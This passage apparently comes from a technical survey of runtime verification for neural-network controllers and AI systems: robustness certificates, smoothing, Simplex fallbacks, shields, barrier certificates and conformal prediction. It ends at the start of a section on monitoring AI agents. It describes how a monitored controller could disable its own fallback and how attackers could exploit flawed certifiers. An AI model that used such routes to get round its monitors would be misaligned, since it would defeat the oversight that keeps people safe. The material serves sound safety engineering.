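|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits | 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Driver alertness | 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| Driver alertness | 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.9% | 1.23% |

They conclude that the cascade rarely needs the exact check. That is fair for the digits at ε = 0.3, but in the last row the exact check has to run on 12% of inputs. The alarm rates are a bigger problem. On ordinary test inputs, with no attack, a system that uses its fallback whenever it lacks a proof would do so for 8% of the digits at the smaller distance and 55% at the larger one. For the driver-alertness network, the figures are 46% and 58%.

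The exact check is meant to prevent unnecessary alarms, but it prevented almost none in these tests. Of 43,638 queries, it changed about two from "inconclusive" to "robust". In every other case it settled, it found a counterexample, which confirmed the alarm. Stopping after the first check would therefore have led to the same action on almost every input. One likely reason is that Mangal and Pasareanu trained both networks with the same Lipschitz bound that the first check uses, which keeps that bound tight. On a network without such training, the first check would probably fail more often, so the exact check would run more often and have more unnecessary alarms to prevent.

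They report no running times, so I use made-up ones to illustrate the formula. If the checks took one millisecond, 50 milliseconds and one minute, the average would be about half a second for the first row of the table and seven seconds for the last, nearly all of it from the exact check. The average is little help to a car that has a tenth of a second per frame, because an input that needs the exact check would still take a minute.

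When time runs out without a proof, the system should treat the check as failed, even if the attack found no counterexample. If the fallback is easy to reverse, the system can start it as soon as the first check fails and cancel it if a proof arrives. If the exact check finishes too late to affect the decision, any counterexample it finds can still help engineers retrain the network.

A pass in the first check ends the cascade, so an error there goes unnoticed. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that an attacker could exploit earlier implementations of this kind of check. Many of them use a method that can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. If the estimate for the braking network were 2 instead of 2.83, the check would certify a distance of 0.5, although the decision flips at 0.45. Tobler and colleagues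 wrote a new certifier and proved it correct in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that a program meets its specification.

Cascading networks requires more care than cascading checkers. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) examines systems that pass an input from one network to the next until one can certify its answer, and shows that these systems' certificates are unsound. The second network may certify "stop sign" at one input while the first certifies "speed limit" at a neighbouring input, so the system's answer changes even though each network's certificate is correct.

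### Voting over noisy copies

For a large network, the first check is often too loose and the exact check too slow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier around the network instead of analysing it. The new classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise changes every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

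Suppose the network gives class A to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then answers A for every input within the distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels.

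The proof considers what happens when the input moves by a distance δ and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Nobody knows where the network's answers change, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement that fits p. This is a flat border at right angles to the movement, with every other answer on the far side. The probability of A then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ).

In the example, the lower bound on A's probability is 91% after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1. At 1.16 it reaches 50%, and A may lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone are not enough to certify a larger distance.

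The procedure estimates p because it can't be computed exactly for a neural network. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 more to count that class's votes. It uses the count to calculate a lower limit for p that is correct with probability 99.9%. Roughly 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give a limit of 0.99. If the limit isn't above one half, the procedure abstains.

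One certificate takes 100,100 passes through the network, compared with one pass for an ordinary answer. In 2019, this took 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. The smoothed ImageNet classifier was certifiably correct on 49% of images at a distance of 0.5 and on 12% at a distance of 3.

The procedure uses most of the passes to certify larger distances. The table shows the largest distance it can certify with σ = 0.5 when the network gives every copy the same answer.

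| Noisy copies | Largest certified distance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

An engineer who needs only a distance of 0.5 can stop much earlier. After the first copies are used to pick a likely class, fewer than 50 more are enough if the network assigns them all to that class. Only inputs with divided votes need a longer run. The two stages must share the permitted 0.1% chance of error, because either can go wrong.

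A smoothed answer takes much less computation without a certified distance. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who wants the system to use its fallback can force an abstention by altering an image until the votes split almost evenly.

Smoothing handles large networks better than a static verifier because it makes no assumptions about what is inside them. The number of passes stays the same as the network grows, so total computation grows only in proportion to the computation in one pass. Frequent use is harder, because every input needs its own votes. With a permitted error of 0.1% per certificate, a million certificates could also include about 1,000 that are wrong. Reducing the permitted error to one in a billion lowers the largest distance in the last row of the table only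 from 1.91 to 1.77.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the product has to use the result of the vote as its answer. Engineers also have to train the network on noisy images, or it may not recognise them. The certified region is a ball, which suits small independent changes to pixels but not fog or camera rotation. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have since adapted the noise to certify regions of other shapes, while others have proved negative results about smoothing.

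### Replacing an answer that would violate a property

When a robustness check fails, the system has to find another response. Dong and colleagues prepare one in advance by making a repaired copy of the network for each part of the input set where the proof fails.

The braking network needs one repair. At speeds of 11 m/s and above, a verifier can prove that the car brakes at every distance up to 20 m. From 10 to 11 m/s, there is a counterexample at 20 m and 10 m/s, where h₁ is 0. The repair sets h₁ to 0.2 throughout this part of the input range. Since h₂ is 0 up to 20 m, y is always 0.2 there and the car brakes. At runtime, a gate uses the repaired copy if the distance and speed are within this part, and the original otherwise.

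In ACAS Xu, 34 of the 45 networks violate the same safety property. Each of these networks had between 2 and 22 parts that needed repair, and the method repaired 98.46% of them by changing about three of the 300 neurons in each. This took around six minutes per network, nearly all of it spent running the verifier. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls into a part the method can't repair. Together, the gates and the alarm cover every input to which the property applies.

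The results for image classifiers are less useful in practice. Each of those 551 repairs covers only a small neighbourhood of one chosen image, so a new photograph will almost always fall outside all of them and go to the original network. Robustness proved around test images has the same limitation. Using a repaired copy for every input isn't an alternative, because the copies of the largest network kept on average only 60% of the original's accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

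### Answers that come with their own evidence

For some problems, a simple program can check the answer without examining the network. If a network outputs x = 3 as a solution to x² + x = 12, the program substitutes 3 and gets 12. The check is the same no matter how the network found the number or how many parameters it has.

Other answers need supporting evidence. Suppose a network claims that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. Dividing both numbers by 18 shows that it is a common divisor, but not that it is the greatest. The network can supply two more numbers, 4 and −5, as evidence:

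4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Because 252 × 4 − 198 × 5 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. If the network had answered 9, it could not have given whole-number multipliers to support that answer, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The check takes a few multiplications and never accepts a wrong answer.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to produce such evidence. In their general setting, a conventional program, the verifier, may question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects the answer. Two conditions define a good verifier:

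- **Completeness:** for every input, some prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above a small number s.

Soundness holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code. The model's guarantee holds only on average. The model is β-self-proving if, on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − s, where s is the soundness error, the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. A user with one particular answer doesn't need that average, because the verifier checks that answer.

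Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, to find greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. Without proofs, it was right 99.8% of the time. In the first method below, the model learns from examples of accepted proofs. The second adds reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own proofs and learns from the ones the verifier accepts. The third uses only examples, but they include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the divisor. The last column is calculated from the other two.

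| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| Accepted proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
| Proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

The miss rate is zero in every row because s is zero for this verifier. A false alarm is a correct answer for which the model failed to give valid evidence. Better training reduces false alarms, and the user can also ask again or try another model. Repeated attempts are harmless with this verifier, but if a verifier can accept wrong answers, each attempt adds to the risk of accepting one.

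This check depends less on the size of the network than any other check in this section. The verifier's work depends on the problem and the evidence, and engineers can retrain the model without changing the verifier. A larger model may even raise fewer false alarms if it is better at finding proofs. The main restriction is that each kind of problem needs its own sound verifier, and Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each kind.

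Amit and colleagues point out that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation. For narrower classes of problems, researchers have built proof systems in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time.

### Machine-checked mathematics

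In mathematics, one checker can work for many problems. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. Amit and colleagues regard models that write Lean proofs as self-proving models for one particular proof system. Checking these proofs doesn't require verifying the model that wrote them, or even having access to it. Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary prose, so errors in it can go unnoticed.

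To check a prose proof, readers have to rely on human referees or other language models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured how well models judge proofs written in a deliberately simple notation, mostly using a formal system to determine the correct verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. These error rates range from 8% to 19%, though newer models may do better.

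The same model can also give different verdicts on the same proof. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), two open models graded each written proof up to seven times. The share of proofs on which all of a model's verdicts agreed fell slowly as the number of attempts rose. Lean applies the same rules every time, so checking a proof again gives the same result.

### When the checked statement is the wrong one

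A checker verifies the property that someone specified, which may not be the one they intended. Suppose the checker for greatest common divisors tested only whether the answer divides both numbers. A network could then pass every check by always answering 1. The checker would be sound for common divisors, but it would not verify that the answer is the greatest one.

Formal mathematics has the same weakness. If a mistake makes the conditions of a theorem impossible to satisfy, the theorem is true because it applies to nothing, and the proof assistant accepts it. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement. They can skip the proof, which may be hundreds of pages long, so the checker still saves most of the work. But reading the statements of hundreds of theorems may still take experts a long time.

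The checkable part of an answer can also be less important than the rest. A program can easily confirm that a delivery route visits every address and uses only open roads. It is much harder to determine whether a shorter route exists, and the network may be unable to produce compact evidence either way. The simple check is enough if the company needs only a legal route, but not if it needs the shortest one.

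Many tasks, such as spotting pedestrians or summarising a text fairly, have no such checker. A robustness certificate can show that the answer "no pedestrian" is stable under small changes to the pixels, but the answer may still be wrong.

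## Blocking unsafe actions and switching to a safe controller

A monitor can work out where a steering command would leave the car. If a simple, verified controller could still keep the car safe from there, the car can carry out the command, even if it's a poor one. The monitor can't check that the command is correct, the way a program can check a greatest common divisor, because nobody knows what the correct command would have been.

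Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this arrangement in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Engineers now call it the Simplex architecture. A complex controller acts by default, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted one when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

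*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works but can't prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program in isolation and let it rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any. A small verified program then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person does the fast program's job.

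Sha's rule for a controller is to reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept all others. His example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

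The arrangement works only if faults in the complex controller can't spread. A neural network that overwrites shared memory or keeps the processor busy could disable its own fallback. Sha therefore wants engineers to prove that the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller always runs on time.

### The last moment to switch

A car travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Braking to a stop takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. If 0.3 seconds pass between the distance measurement and the moment the brakes take hold, the car covers another 3 m. With speed v, total delay t and braking a, the monitor must switch while the distance d still satisfies

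d ≥ vt + v²/(2a) = 3 + 10 = 13 m.

When the car is 12 m from the obstacle, it hasn't hit anything, but it is too late to switch to the fallback. The brakes take hold at 9 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. A monitor that checks only whether the car is safe now would miss this. The monitor has to check whether the state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback can keep the system safe from there on.

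| Situation | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Latest switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| Checking takes 0.5 s longer | 8 m | 10 m | 18 m |
| The car travels at 20 m/s | 6 m | 40 m | 46 m |
| A wet road halves the braking | 3 m | 20 m | 23 m |
| The network accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 3.1 m | 11.9 m | 15 m |

If the check takes half a second longer, the switching point moves back by 5 m, and the fallback takes over in situations that the network might have handled well. The last row matters because the network stays in control during the delay and may take the worst possible action. The 13 m figure is safe only if something prevents the car from accelerating during those 0.3 seconds.

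The same reasoning works for any system. Let R be the set of recoverable states. The network may keep control only if every state the system could reach before the fallback can next take over is in R. If this check passes, the system will still be in R when the fallback can next take over. If it fails, the fallback takes over now, from a state that the previous check guaranteed would be in R. The system therefore stays safe however long it runs.

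Like the proof for the braking guard, this argument holds for a network of any size. The guarantee is absolute if the measurements are correct, the check always finishes in time and the model of the car is right. For example, on ice that allows braking of only 1 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, so switching at 13 m doesn't prevent the collision.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) applies this arrangement to aircraft, mainly unmanned ones, under the name run-time assurance. ASTM, an international standards organisation, still listed this edition, F3269-21, as active in March 2026. The standard covers any "complex function" that engineers haven't developed under accepted aviation practices, such as a neural network or a car component whose source code is unavailable. Designers surround this function with a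 component that validates the input data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function. These components must be as dependable as a safety assessment requires.

The standard uses two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and if the system crosses it, the arrangement has failed. The monitor switches to the fallback at an inner boundary, which must be far enough inside the outer one for the fallback to keep the system from crossing it. For the car, the outer boundary is contact with the obstacle and the inner one is 13 m away from it. Designers must account for the full time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to select and start the fallback.

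ASTM also recommends setting the inner boundary so that the false alarm rate is acceptable, and preventing frequent switching between controllers. For example, a car that switches to the safe controller at 13 m could wait until the road is clear for 20 m before the network takes control again.

The arrangement protects an aircraft only where both the monitor and the fallback work. If D_M is the set of conditions in which engineers can assure the monitors and D_F the set in which they can assure the fallbacks, the protected set is

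D = D_M ∩ D_F.

If a car's monitor works only in daylight and its fallback only on dry roads, the car is protected only on dry roads in daylight. The standard requires designers to prevent anyone from using the system outside these conditions, so something has to detect rain and dusk.

One intended benefit is that designers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This suits a network that developers often retrain. The standard also warns against using run-time assurance as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

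The standard's detailed example is a system, installed on US Air Force F-16s, that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Here the complex function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or incapacitated. The pilot flies until impact is imminent. An autopilot then performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. This shows that the arrangement is practical in service, though with a human in place of the neural network.

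### Shields and their lookahead

The Simplex architecture replaces the network's action with the fallback controller's, whereas a shield removes the unsafe actions and lets the network choose among the rest. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a factory where a service robot inspects machines while transport robots carry parts through corridors that may be too narrow for two robots. At a junction, a shield would stop the service robot from entering a corridor that a transport robot is about to enter, but let it take any other.

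An offline shield rates every action in every state before deployment. If the environment is deterministic, the model is correct and the shield is active, the system never enters an unsafe state. But the number of ratings grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each robot can be in 100 places, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and four have 100 million, and the shield has to rate several actions for each joint position.

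An online shield rates actions for safety while the system is running, and only in states that the system could reach soon. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute these ratings between decisions, for example while a robot is moving along a corridor and has nothing to decide until the next junction.

1. When the robot enters a corridor, the shield works out every situation it could meet at the next junction, given how the other robots might move.
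2. For each action available there, the shield models the following steps, up to a fixed number called the horizon. It computes the lowest probability of a collision that the robot could achieve after taking that action.
3. The shield blocks the actions that carry too much risk.
4. If another robot makes a decision in the meantime, the shield updates its ratings.

"The lowest probability" assumes that the robot will choose the safest option at every later junction, which a learned controller may not do. Könighofer and colleagues mention a stricter version that assumes the worst later choices.

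A shield's risk limit is usually relative to the risk of the safest action. The shield allows an action if its risk multiplied by a constant δ is no greater than the lowest risk available. With δ = 0.5 and collision risks of 1%, 1.5% and 10%, the limit is 2%, so the shield blocks only the last action. If the risks are 30%, 40% and 90%, the limit is 60%, and the robot may take the action with a 40% risk. This rule always leaves at least one action, but that action may be unsafe. A fixed limit is stricter, and when no action meets it, the shield allows only the safest one.

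Könighofer and colleagues tested the shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake moves along corridors and collects apples. The shield had to keep the player's snake from hitting itself or the other snake. The researchers timed 200 calculations on one map.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| 20 steps | Under 1 s | About 3 s |
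| Close to 30 steps | Over 10 s | Minutes |

Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 hardly changed these times, although the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with length. In an earlier study, an offline shield for a similar game took about six hours to compute with a horizon of ten steps. That game had different rules and more opponents, so the comparison is only rough. The computation for online shielding still grows exponentially, but with the horizon, which an engineer can choose, rather than with the size of the environment.

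With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent trained and playing with a shield won 96 of 100 games, while one without a shield won 54. Könighofer and colleagues then trained a neural network to play recklessly by rewarding it for cutting off its opponent. Each trained version played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
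|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

No agent lost a game to a collision while the shield was active. When the shield was removed, the three agents that had trained with one did worse than the agent that had trained without one, because the shield had kept them from making mistakes they needed to learn from. Penalties for blocked actions made up for only part of this. An engineer who trains a network with a shield therefore has to keep the shield in the product and run it at every decision.

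The calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, so the robot must be able to wait for the result. A factory robot can usually do that, but a car in traffic can't. The robot can also end up in a place where every remaining action is risky, because the danger lay beyond the horizon when it made its choice. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points. The guarantee is probabilistic, covers only the steps within the horizon, and depends on how well the model predicts the other agents.

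### Bounding every state the car can reach

A monitor can also compute a reachable set, which contains every state that the system could enter within a certain time. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m ahead. If the monitor allows for any braking up to 5 m/s² and any acceleration up to 2 m/s², the car will have travelled between 7.5 and 11 m after one second and between 10 and 24 m after two. The reachable set therefore includes a collision if the monitor looks two seconds ahead, but not if it looks only one second ahead.

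The monitor can narrow the range by analysing the network that drives the car. If a verifier proves that the network brakes at between 1 and 2 m/s² in all these states, the car travels between 16 and 18 m in two seconds, and the check passes. This avoids a false alarm, but the verifier has to analyse the network again at every check, so each check takes more computation as the network gets larger.

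Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried this on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 100 demonstrations of a left turn, none of which included an obstacle. They then put obstacles in the robot's path, which it detected with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. Every 0.2 seconds, a verification tool called POLAR-Express computed a set guaranteed to contain every state the network could steer the robot into. If the set overlapped an obstacle, a conventional controller took over and steered around it. The tool kept analysing the network meanwhile, and the network resumed control once its reachable set no longer overlapped an obstacle.

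The robot got round single obstacles and groups of obstacles. Looking further ahead made it more cautious. With 10 verification steps in each check, the avoidance controller drove for 21 seconds, or 27% of the journey. With 30 steps it drove for 29 seconds, or 32%, which means the whole journey grew from about 78 to 89 seconds. A longer check lets the robot react to obstacles earlier, but the bounds become looser with each step, which can trigger an unnecessary switch. More precise calculations also take longer. With 10 steps, only the less precise settings finished within 0.2 seconds on average.

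A passed check guarantees safety for everything the modelled robot can do until the end of the lookahead, but not beyond it. Yang and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the avoidance controller can take over safely from every state in the set. A proof of this would be needed to extend the guarantee. The case study shows that a small network can be analysed repeatedly while the robot drives, but the safety argument is incomplete. The robot's low speed also helped, because at its maximum of 0.22 m/s it moves about 4 cm between checks, whereas a car at 10 m/s moves 2 m.

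### Checking a certificate only where the system is going

Static verifiers have proved safety certificates for systems with up to six state variables. A barrier function is a certificate of this kind. It assigns a number B to each state, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or more in every starting state.
2. B is below zero in every unsafe state.
3. While B is zero or more, the controller never lets it fall below zero.

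A system that meets all three can't reach an unsafe state. For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², a suitable function is the distance left over after braking,

B = d − v²/10.

When the car is 13 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, B = 3. Under full braking, this distance and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays at 3 and the car stops 3 m short of the obstacle. Requiring B to be at least zero when the brakes take effect is equivalent to the switching condition above.

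For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as B and then have to verify the three conditions. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check them during use, in the region the system could reach soon. They compare the work by counting test points on a grid. If a check needs 100 points along each variable, covering a space with six variables takes a trillion points, while following one path takes about 100. The actual reduction in work is smaller, because the exact path isn't known in advance and the monitor has to check a region around it.

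The monitor treats the controller as a black box and uses only the limits on its commands, such as the maximum thrust. It uses these limits to compute a cone that contains every state the system could reach within the lookahead. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the check is finished. Otherwise, the monitor finds the part of the certified region's boundary (where B = 0) that lies inside the cone and divides it into pieces on which the same neurons of B are active. B is linear on each piece, so the conditions are easy to check. If any piece violates them, the monitor triggers the fallback.

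The monitor must also detect danger early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose it observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds to make the system safe. Each check must then finish within ε seconds and look h + 2ε seconds ahead, because the calculation can take one interval and its verdict must hold for another, until the next verdict arrives. If a car needs 2 seconds to stop and its monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must look 2.2 seconds ahead.

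Henzinger and colleagues simulated a satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables and a control decision every 0.1 seconds. They compared a static verifier with their monitor on certificates of four sizes.

| Certificate network | Static verification | Average check, looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 50 s | 4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 253 s | 8.2 ms |
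| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 4.0 to 7.8 ms |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Refuted in 6 s | 4.4 to 8.9 ms |

In the last two rows, the lower times are for runs without a violation, and the higher times are for runs in which the monitor found one. For the largest certificate, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. The static verifier had already refuted that certificate in six seconds, so the result for the 8-layer certificate is more useful. Static verification couldn't settle that one in two hours, but the monitor found violations in 5 runs with a 4-second lookahead. The published counts for longer lookaheads on the 8-layer certificate are less reliable because they don't add up to 323.

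A violation means that the certificate no longer supports the safety claim somewhere within the cone, but the satellite wasn't necessarily about to leave the safe region. Henzinger and colleagues don't report how many of the 181 runs would have become unsafe, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

A passed check guarantees safety for the lookahead period if the system model is correct and the calculation finishes in time. Average check times are far below the 100 milliseconds available, but the guarantee holds only if every check meets the deadline. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks near the edge of the certified region may involve many pieces and take longer, and that the fallback may have too little time to act if the system is already close to the edge.

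### Forecasts with a calibrated margin

The methods described so far need a model of how the system moves. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses recorded runs instead. It writes the specification in signal temporal logic, a language for properties with numerical limits and deadlines. One of its specifications requires an aircraft to stay at or above 750 m for the next two seconds. Each run has a margin, which here is its lowest altitude minus 750 m. A positive margin means the run meets the specification.

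A neural network forecasts the altitude, and the monitor calculates the margin from the forecast. The predicted margin may be too large, and conformal prediction measures by how much. Engineers set aside some recorded runs, called calibration runs, that they didn't use to train the network. For each one, they subtract the true margin from the predicted margin to get the error, then sort the errors. Suppose there are 19 calibration runs and a 10% error probability is acceptable. The method takes the 18th smallest error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 40 m, the monitor approves a new run only when its predicted margin is above 40 m.

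The calculation relies on exchangeability, which means that the old and new runs are equally likely to occur in any order. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 90%. Lindemann and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Both assumptions fail if engineers record the runs in summer and the car then drives on ice. Both can also fail after the monitor intervenes, because the rest of that run no longer resembles recorded runs without interventions.

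The guarantee is probabilistic and holds on average over runs and calibration sets. The forecasts may be much worse than average for an aircraft in an unusual dive. The monitor can approve a run that then fails, and the 10% limits how often this happens as a share of all runs. If the monitor approves only one run in five, up to half of the approved runs could fail.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in an F-16 simulator with 5,680 calibration runs and an accepted error of 5%. The forecast was too optimistic by more than the calculated limit in 4 of 100 test runs, and no approved run broke the altitude rule. They also tested two learned controllers that steered a simulated car through a long left turn and had to keep it in its lane, using 200 calibration runs for each. The forecasts exceeded the error limit in 5 of 100 test runs for both controllers. One approved run failed under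 one controller and none under the other. These counts don't show how many good runs the monitor rejected, and a monitor that rejected every run would also have no failures among its approved runs.

A second version of the method limits the forecast error at every future time step. This helps engineers see which part of a specification is at risk, but the accepted error rate has to be divided among the steps. With 200 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The aircraft experiment had enough runs, but for the car, where recording runs took a long time, Lindemann and colleagues used only the simpler version.

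This method is better suited to early warnings than to rare disasters, because its need for data limits how far it can support heavy use. An error probability of δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 calibration runs. An earlier example allowed an average risk of about one in 100 million per action, and engineers would need about 100 million recorded runs to reach that figure directly.

### What grows instead of the network

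The methods become harder to use for different reasons. A guarantee marked "absolute" in the table still depends on a correct model, correct measurements and a check that finishes on time.

| Method | Guarantee | What drives up the computation or data |
|---|---|---|
| Switching while the fallback can still recover | Absolute, no time limit | Complexity of the physical system |
| Offline shield in a deterministic environment | Absolute, no time limit | Number of state variables and actions |
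| Online shield | Probabilistic, finite horizon | Length of the horizon, number of other agents |
| Reachable set of the network | Absolute, finite horizon | Size of the network, length of the lookahead |
| Certificate check during use | Absolute, finite horizon | Size of the certificate, length of the lookahead |
| Conformal prediction | Probabilistic, finite horizon | Calibration runs needed for a small error |

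Only the reachable-set method analyses the learned controller. The other checks would need no more computation if the controller were a thousand times larger, which supports the claim that runtime verification scales better with network size. However, they become harder as the environment gets more complex. On an empty test track, a car's monitor needs only the braking formula, but in city traffic it also has to predict what cyclists and other drivers will do.

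### A correct rule and a false picture

All these checks start from a measured state. A geofence, the boundary of a permitted area, is one of the easier cases. A drone that flies toward the boundary at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² with a delay of 0.3 seconds has to start braking 13 m before it. If the drone's measured position may be wrong by up to 5 m, it has to start 18 m before the boundary. The guard uses a position sensor, so it still works when the network that flies the drone misreads a camera image.

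A guard that protects pedestrians may have to get their positions from a neural network that processes camera images, which makes the system "unassuredly guarded" in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms. If the network outputs a false position, the guard applies a correct rule to it. Engineers could add a margin for errors of a known size, but this doesn't help if the network misses a pedestrian, because there is then no distance to add the margin to.

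The ASTM standard distinguishes assured data, which has enough evidence of quality, from unassured data. The fallback may use only assured data. Unassured data must first pass checks for valid values and for consistency with known physical behaviour, and designers can also compare several sensors. For example, a compass heading of 400 degrees is invalid. A heading of 90 degrees is a valid value even if the aircraft is flying in the opposite direction, but comparing it with the aircraft's recent turns may expose the error.

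These checks are weaker for learned perception. "No pedestrian ahead" is always a valid output, and it is consistent with earlier frames if the network missed the pedestrian in those too. A more elaborate switching rule couldn't catch this error because it would use the same false output, but a second sensor that works differently, such as radar, could.

Two components can also share a source of error without sharing a neural network. In the Turtlebot study, the driving network never receives the obstacle positions, so it can't remove an obstacle from the monitor's data. But the robot estimates its position from the laser scan and a map, and both the network and the verification tool use that estimate. If the estimate is half a metre off, the monitor checks the wrong stretch of floor. Similarly, if a drone's controller and geofence both depend on its satellite receiver, jamming the receiver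 affects both.

The experiments in this section hardly test for such errors. The shield received the snakes' exact positions from the game, and the satellite and aircraft monitors used states from their simulators. Only the Turtlebot study used sensor data, which were also simulated. The results show that the checks can run fast enough and often catch dangerous actions when the state is known, but not how often a car would switch in time if its monitor had to detect the obstacle in a camera image.

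## Checking language models and AI agents while they run

A car's monitor can compare the distance to an obstacle with a limit such as 13 m, but a language model's output contains no comparable number. The same warning about which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas can protect one reader and show another how to make it. A specification of harm would therefore have to cover the reader's purpose and prior knowledge as well as the text. Static verifiers can't help either, because they can't yet verify a whole model of this size.

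An AI agent's actions are easier to check than a language model's text. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service. Each tool call is a discrete event, for example "transfer $100 to Bob", and the calls form a trace like the one in the braking example. Engineers therefore use learned monitors to estimate whether text is harmful, and rules to decide whether an action may go ahead.

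### Classifiers around the model

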